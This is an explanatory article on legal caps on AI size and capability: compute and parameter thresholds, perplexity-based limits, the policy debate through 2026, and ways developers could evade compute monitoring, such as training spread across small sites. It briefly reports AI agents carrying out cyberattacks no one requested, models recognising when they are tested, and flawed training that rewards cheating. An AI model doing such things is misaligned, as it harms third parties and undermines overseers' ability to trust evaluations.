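# Government Backlash and Legal Limits on the Size or Capability of AI Models

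## What a limit on AI capability is

A limit on AI capability is a rule that forbids building or releasing an AI system above a stated size, amount of computation or measured ability. As of December 2026, no enacted law appears to contain such a rule, though a bill in the US Congress would create one. The heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for limits or for a slower pace of development. Several governments already have numerical thresholds in their AI rules. These are easy to mistake for limits, but nearly all of them have milder effects than a ban.

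### Models, parameters and training compute

Chatbots and coding assistants run on models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow instructions a person wrote. Nearly all current models are neural networks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, a neural network passes data through layers of small processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), treats weights and parameters as the same thing, as most engineers do. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size usually means its parameter count.

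In outline, a developer trains a language model by giving it a passage and hiding what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts each of the model's parameters, or weights, slightly to make the true next token more probable, and moves on to the next passage. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode a great deal about language and the world, in a form that no one wrote and that is hard to read. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights in modern systems at hundreds of billions to trillions, and point out that no one can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal.

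Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a common type of model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, since each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore take about

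$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

That figure is a total number of operations. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of hardware. A cluster of chips that sustains $10^{18}$ FLOP/s would need about 69 days for this training run. People often use "compute" to mean the total, the speed or the chips themselves, so a call to "limit compute" can refer to any of them.

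Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but training compute is only a rough guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. It also reports that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation while the model is answering, rather than from size alone.

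### Named bans, trigger thresholds and capability caps

The bluntest kind of rule applies to a named product. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. Around the same time, an advocacy organisation asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A ban like this requires no measurement and no theory of what makes a model dangerous, but it leaves equally capable rivals on sale.

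A trigger threshold is a number above which a developer has extra duties, such as testing or reporting, but may still build the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, describes it as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value. Under US banking law, for example, the Federal Reserve supervises banks with 250 billion dollars or more in assets more closely, but they may still operate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, above which a model counts by default as posing "systemic risk". The example model above, at $6 \times 10^{24}$, falls below it. If its developer had used twice as much training data, the model would have crossed the threshold, and the developer could still have sold it in Europe, but with more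 obligations.

A capability cap is a rule that forbids building or releasing a model above a stated size, training compute or measured ability. US consumer law similarly caps lead at 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products. The clearest drafted example for AI is the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. Their draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, which is a strict trigger threshold, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover the example model and new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$),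 both of which were already in use when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft.

A number in an AI law is usually a threshold that triggers scrutiny rather than a ban. Besides the European figure, the best known is the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also brought scrutiny without a prohibition and which his successor's administration has since rescinded. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), legislators rely on training compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance and direct a regulator's attention to them. A headline saying that a government has "set a limit" in FLOP may therefore refer to a threshold that developers are allowed to exceed.

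A cap can also use a description of abilities instead of a number, as would the bill in Congress that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A temporary cap is a moratorium, a ban that lasts until a date or until someone meets a condition.

### What a cap could count

Five quantities come up in laws and proposals.

- Parameter count measures how big the model is, and the AI Act already lists it among the criteria that the European regulator may weigh.
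- Training compute measures how much arithmetic went into making the model, whatever its final size.
- Computer speed, in FLOP/s or in numbers of chips, restricts the machinery instead of the model: Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars, outside monitored facilities.
- Test results measure what the finished model can do, for instance how well it finds vulnerabilities in software.
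- Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better prediction, and in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on it.

Bommasani and colleagues compare such quantities by when they become known, how hard they are to measure and whether an outsider can check them. Timing matters more for a cap than for a trigger threshold, because a rule against building a model has to rely on something the developer knows before the model exists. Training compute meets this requirement, since developers estimate it in advance to plan their budgets. Test results measure what people fear much more directly, but they are available only after training. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses the effect of step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity.

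Bommasani and colleagues recommend using training compute as an easy first filter, never on its own. Algorithms improve so quickly that any compute threshold soon becomes outdated, and compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. These objections weigh more heavily against a cap, because a cap that catches a harmless model stops anyone from building it, while a trigger threshold only makes its developer do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Scher and colleagues instead argue that because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, the limit should be low, and the treaty should restrict research into better algorithms as well.

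### From an open letter to a bill

The campaign for limits took its present shape on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute, and the signatories said that point had come.

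The letter gave no numerical threshold. Nine days later, in its published answers to questions, the institute suggested that training compute was a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Its staff used "larger than GPT-4" and "more powerful than GPT-4" interchangeably, which was a smaller mistake in 2023 than it would be now. They also said six months was too short for other countries to catch up. No general pause followed. By November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had put the idea into draft treaty language, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

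The institute's next big campaign replaced the six-month limit with conditions. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The first signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, along with people from well outside AI research, such as Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. Later counts conflict, with 71,390 on the statement's own site and 134,015 on the institute's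 list of its letters.

Signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. One described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch announcement, quotes Russell as saying that it is not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Strictly, it is a moratorium that would last until two conditions are met, with no fixed end date. The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met.

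In 2026, calls to slow or stop AI development began to come from people in a position to act on them. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives two early examples. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed trying to slow down if other countries did the same. On September 3, Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Days later, OpenAI's top scientist, Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" and said he expected the laboratories to slow down voluntarily, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution'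 With Pace of AI* (2026). By September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill, and current employees of AI companies were endorsing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei (2026) made his own case that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He thinks that has changed. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks no one had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the industry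 needed to "pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

Company heads and members of Congress mean different things by a limit. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, but they gave no figure. The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation to slow the most advanced developers but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that slowing down would not be enough and that Congress should pass the ban (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

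### Could a cap come, would it work, and can companies head it off?

Whether governments could impose a cap depends largely on politics. Surveys measure how many people say they want one, though respondents give up nothing by saying yes. Votes show how much that opinion matters to voters compared with other issues. Legal texts show how far legislatures have gone and which agencies have the power to refuse a model rather than only ask questions about it. Government actions against particular AI systems show how quickly officials move once something has alarmed them, and on what legal grounds. Forecasters can combine this evidence into odds, which deserve about as much trust as those forecasters have earned on earlier questions about AI.

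It is easier to study whether a cap would work when the cap is a specific number, because researchers can list the models above it and estimate how soon a smaller model will match them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own proposal. What a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of training compute rises quickly, so a model trained at the permitted limit some years from now would be more capable than one trained there today, perhaps much more. Measurements of models don't show how people behave under a limit, but researchers can study that in the history of other technologies on which governments have imposed numeric limits or outright bans. The record shows whether companies complied, how they got around the rules and how long the rules survived.

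Companies could also forestall a cap, or weaken an eventual law, through self-regulation, meaning rules they adopt and police themselves, without legal force. Economic models can work out when an industry gains from doing this, and experiments can test whether voluntary steps reduce people's support for a law, but most of that work concerns other industries. The AI companies' own record is more direct evidence, and people already dispute it. In its release on the superintelligence bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back them up. OpenAI's leaders say that in September they paused training and evaluation of their most capable models to do safety work, and that this put them at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has also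 delayed its next model, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's view that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

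## Measurements of what a size limit would restrict

A cap in FLOP and a cap in parameters can look like the same rule in different units, because a developer who wants a bigger model normally has to do more arithmetic to train it. For one kind of model the conversion is easy. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes the usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per training token, as

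$$C = 6ND,$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. A developer with a fixed $C$ still has to choose between a large model that sees little text and a small model that sees a lot. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and concluded that size and text should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting $D = 20N$ into the formula gives

$$C = 120N^2, \qquad N = \sqrt{C/120}.$$

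| Compute cap | Largest efficient model | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 91 billion parameters | 1.8 trillion |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 289 billion parameters | 5.8 trillion |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 913 billion parameters | 18 trillion |

These sizes are rough estimates. Each would be about a tenth smaller at 25 training tokens per parameter instead of 20. Training compute grows with the square of model size, so a compute cap ten times higher allows a model only about 3.2 times as large.

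### Why a parameter count misleads

The conversion works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models are instead mixtures of experts. Parts of these networks come in many alternative versions, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The unused experts add to the parameter count but not to the arithmetic, so $N$ in the formula has to be the number of active parameters.

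Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give nearly $10^{26}$ operations, about thirty times too many. For DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, the method uses 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens to get $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which matches the figure its developer reports.

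Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, almost the same amount of text as Kimi K2. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, less than half as many as Kimi K2, but training it took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly thirteen times as much compute. A cap at 500 billion parameters would forbid Kimi K2 and allow Llama 3.1-405B, while a cap at $10^{25}$ FLOP would do the opposite.

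A developer can also keep a model small and train it for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or around 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is more than ninety times the efficient ratio. Meta had a commercial reason to do this. The cost of each answer depends on the number of active parameters, so a company that expects heavy use can spend more on training once and save on every answer. Extra training has diminishing returns. In Rahman's model, a run that uses seven times the efficient number of tokens is worth about 62% of the same compute spent efficiently, and at 21 times the figure is 37%. A parameter cap would therefore make a given level of ability more expensive to reach, but a developer willing to train for longer could still match models somewhat larger than the cap.

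Distillation weakens a parameter cap further. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate answers produced by a larger one, the teacher. The student ends up better than its size and training compute would suggest because it benefits from the teacher's training. Developers can also distill their rivals' models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only some of that difference. The rest comes from things like copying efficiency methods that the leaders have already proved, buying the same training exercises for less, and theft.

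Under a cap, student models could still learn from teacher models that developers trained before the cap or outside its reach. But students would eventually have little left to learn if nobody built better teachers. ChinaTalk makes a similar point about release delays: if American companies delayed each new model by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

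### How a compute cap loses force

Training compute avoids the mixture-of-experts problem because it measures the arithmetic a developer actually does. A worse problem is that the same amount of arithmetic produces a better model every year.

GPT-4, from 2023, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train by the estimate that Rahman uses, and GPT-5, from 2025, took about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than $10^{26}$, many of them far less. If a government had responded to the 2023 open letter with a cap at $10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly five times what GPT-4 took, most of the 2026 Claude models would have been legal.

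How fast this happens is uncertain, which matters a great deal for anyone choosing a limit. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an earlier estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of compute by 2.8 a year, doubling it about every eight months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The table gives the lifetimes of a cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP calculated from these rates, and its middle row is only there to illustrate the range between them.

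| Yearly gain from algorithms | A $10^{24}$ run matches today's $10^{25}$ run after | It matches today's $10^{26}$ run after | To stay as strict, the cap must halve every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3.6 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 2 months |

The rate may be rising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, with access to confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. According to *KI macht sich selber besser*, a report by the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was convinced that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. AI's contribution to the research might explain 80% of the acceleration, though METR called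 that figure uncertain. A cap on training compute would not have addressed the cause of this acceleration.

Gundlach and colleagues have an argument that cuts in an odd direction here. They use a formula, which other researchers fitted to experiments, for the prediction error $L$ of an efficiently trained model (lower is better):

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

The error comes to 1.90, 1.84 and 1.80 at $10^{24}$, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor of 1.7, so each step gains less. The paper then compares a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader's advantage widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. If that is right, a cap would do little harm in the long run but would also prevent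 little, since developers well below it would end up with models close to the ones it forbade.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among commercial models in a fixed price band, the gap to the best model closed quickly. When they sorted models by parameter count instead, the gap stayed constant or grew, and they call those data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds once developers go beyond human text and train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Most recent models get a lot of this training.

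#### More computing at the time of use

A model can also use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may require only $10^{24}$ in one that samples and reasons at length. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results. The trade-off between computation in training and in use is well established, and Ansari found that the European, American and British threshold rules all leave out computation in use.

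Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use much more computing per answer, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. It came from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they had less room to benefit from extra computing.

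Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a huge amount of computing per answer, only large clusters can run it that way, and a regime that monitors large clusters already covers them. This gives cap supporters a partial defense, but it fails if a modest amount of computing is enough, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

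#### Reuse of existing models

Ansari lists three more ways to stay below a threshold, drawn from earlier work. A developer can fine-tune (train further) a smaller existing model, build a new model from components of old ones, or enlarge an existing model and continue training it. In each case the new run starts with abilities produced by someone else's earlier compute, so a rule that counts only the new run misses most of the total. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a separate, lower ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP for fine-tuning. That ceiling would be hard to apply to models whose weights are already public. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and Barnett argues that no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

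#### Training spread over many sites

Regulators expect to find large training runs because they need large data centres, which draw enough power to show up on satellite images and in grid records. Rahman, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether a developer could avoid detection by spreading the training across separate sites. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while on its own share of the data. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of what changed, average them, and continue training. Because these exchanges are infrequent and brief, an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection is enough, whereas data centres use links thousands of times faster.

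Rahman simulated an evader who has up to two years and keeps every site within the draft treaty's limit on unregistered clusters, the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Scattered hardware produces a worse model, so the last column below gives the compute that an ordinary, efficient run would need to reach the same quality.

| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
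| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 | \$1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 34 | \$31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | \$91 million | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 4,706 | \$3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

Stricter caps are easier to evade. Two small rooms of chips would be enough to get around a limit of $10^{24}$. Evading a limit of $10^{26}$ would take thousands of secret sites and billions of dollars, and would produce a model something like GPT-4.

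These results come from a simulator. Rahman took its settings from published experiments and extrapolated upward, mostly with pessimistic assumptions about how well the methods scale. The best real-world check is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on distributed hardware. Its machines spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data, and its developers compressed the traffic 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, far better than the simulator had first assumed. The table also leaves out the difficulty of keeping 34 sites secret, let alone 4,706.

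### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit based on perplexity would avoid the problem of better algorithms, because perplexity measures the trained model rather than what went into it. A tester runs the model on text it has never seen and records the probability $p$ that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over all the tokens, and the perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 0.99 the perplexity is 2.7, meaning that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76 it is 2.1. Researchers often quote the loss and call it perplexity, or log-perplexity, since each number determines the other.

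#### Pachocki's case

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki bases his argument for the measure on the view that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, creates nearly all the abilities of modern AI. On this view, prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out what is already there. The scores of OpenAI's own models on its main test set, the company's internal code, fit this view fairly well. GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Models below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another.

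Nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki sees this as a reason to measure loss, because ordinary tests check for abilities that somebody has already thought of, and developers soon max them out, while every team keeps trying to lower its loss. He expects further abilities that he cannot name at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, noted that Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit.

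The proposed perplexity limit also has a technical advantage over a compute cap. If AI finds a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the arithmetic, a compute cap immediately becomes less effective, but a perplexity limit does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who had doubts about using perplexity as the measure for slowing AI down but thought it much better than compute for this reason.

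#### How fast the number is falling

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's reading of the data, which covers 13 models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit of two straight lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This makes it hard to say how soon a limit would take effect. Starting from a model at 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two years and nine months at the old rate, but in less than five months at the new one.

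Which rate will last depends on why the trend accelerated. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it says that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests a one-off catch-up: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then in the spring of 2026 two years of accumulated research went into one model, with larger runs soon after. If so, the trend should flatten again. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that METR should have tested it before more dramatic explanations. It seems to me the sensible starting point, but a handful of models over less than a year can't settle the question.

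thezvi also reports a worry that the shape of the curve may come partly from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so per-token scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

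#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's loss curve. He praised loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests into one number.

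| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

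The measure is also easy to cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, and so stay within a limit at almost no cost. A limit would give developers a reason to do this, but OpenAI's historical data come from years when everyone at the company wanted the loss to be as good as possible, so they can't be used to answer this objection.

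Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage of training. In that stage, models learn by pursuing rewards, and a badly designed exercise can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Models with more pretraining also did better on its automated misalignment scores (lower is better): 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four compared, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to trust. If the pattern is real, though, a limit on pretraining would shift developers towards building the kind of model that misbehaves more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single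 AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related danger from Kaplan's reply, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then jump ahead when the limit rises.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture reasoning, and he asked for limits based on it "and other measurements". The table is therefore a strong argument against limiting loss alone, but a weak one against a limit that combines loss with a capability score, which is close to what Kaplan recommends. The objections about cheating and reinforcement learning are harder to answer, because adding a second measurement doesn't remove the incentive to do badly on the first.

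PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Comparison is difficult because developers use different tokenizers, training texts and test sets, and OpenAI's test set is private code that no rival can use. A regulator could give every company the same secret text and score the results per character instead of per token, but it would still have to choose the text. A test set of computer code would favour models trained on a lot of code, and a developer could make its model appear weaker by training it on less code.

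Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of 0, and nobody knows how low the real minimum is. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Gundlach and colleagues read the flattening curve in nearly the opposite way, as a sign that rival models are becoming alike. The events of 2026 favour Pachocki, since OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. A regulator who set limits at equal steps in loss would then be allowing a bigger jump in ability with each step.

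A capability score is available only after a model has been trained. It also depends on which tests it includes, as Epoch AI's four measures show, and tests become less useful as models improve. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. By 2023, regulators could no longer have used a cap based on a 2020 test score to distinguish between models.

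### The supporters' answer and its price

Most supporters of compute caps accept that any fixed cap becomes less effective over time. They still favor limiting compute, partly because chips are physical objects that only a few factories make. They plan to keep lowering the cap and to slow the developments that weaken it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit, with the power to act quickly. When capability tests show that a developer has reached a known level of performance with less compute than before, the panel would lower the limit to match, with a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The weakness is delay, since the panel learns of an improvement only after somebody has used it. If the panel meets annually, a safety margin can cover the change between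 meetings when algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, but not when they become 60 times as efficient.

Lowering the cap also restricts more models. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. A cap that began at $10^{24}$ and fell threefold a year would reach that level in just over a year, or in about three and a half months at the fastest estimated rate. The regime Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models, so the burden would fall on new ones, including the many that pose no danger.

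The plan depends on knowing where the chips are. Barnett's version would move all AI chips above a small number into monitored data centres, track production so that new chips go nowhere else, fit the hardware with devices that detect forbidden training, and let rival countries verify all of it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add a global registry, identity checks on buyers, production quotas and ceilings built into the chips, but say that the hardware changes in particular are not ready. Rahman wants the register to count memory as well as speed to help catch scattered training, because the cheapest evasion schemes often use older chips with a lot of memory for their speed, which a register based on speed alone would miss. Rahman would also rely on whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

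The size of cluster that escapes registration has to fall over time too. Suppose the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s had to fall as fast as algorithms improve. It would reach a single chip in two and a half years if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, or in eight months if they became 60 times as efficient each year. Barnett says compute-based control would probably become infeasible eventually, for example once one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. By then, inspectors would have moved from a few dozen giant data centres to universities and small companies, and then to private homes.

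Controls on how people use models would have still greater drawbacks. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that commercial technology for fifteen was already in production. None was adequate against a capable state trying to evade it, and monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. If states stopped trusting the monitoring devices, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, which would also end the economic benefit of the models running on those chips.

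Restrictions on research would do more than any other part of the plan to keep the size limit meaningful, but they are also the most foreign to how science normally works. Barnett thinks some would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. They would cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable or scattered training more practical. Governments could enforce them by keeping track of the relevant researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is feasible only because fairly few people can currently push the frontier forward. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and governments would have trouble proving that they had no secret programmes of their own. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so late restrictions would leave every earlier discovery in circulation. Restrictions would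 also do much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

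## Laws, bills and treaty drafts that use numbers

Nearly all legislators have chosen training compute as their measure despite its weaknesses, and most have settled on a threshold of $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP. The consequences of crossing the threshold vary much more than the number. The EU AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill both use $10^{25}$, but the Act requires a developer that passes it to notify a regulator and do safety work, while the American bill would require the developer to stop.

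### Laws that attach duties to a number

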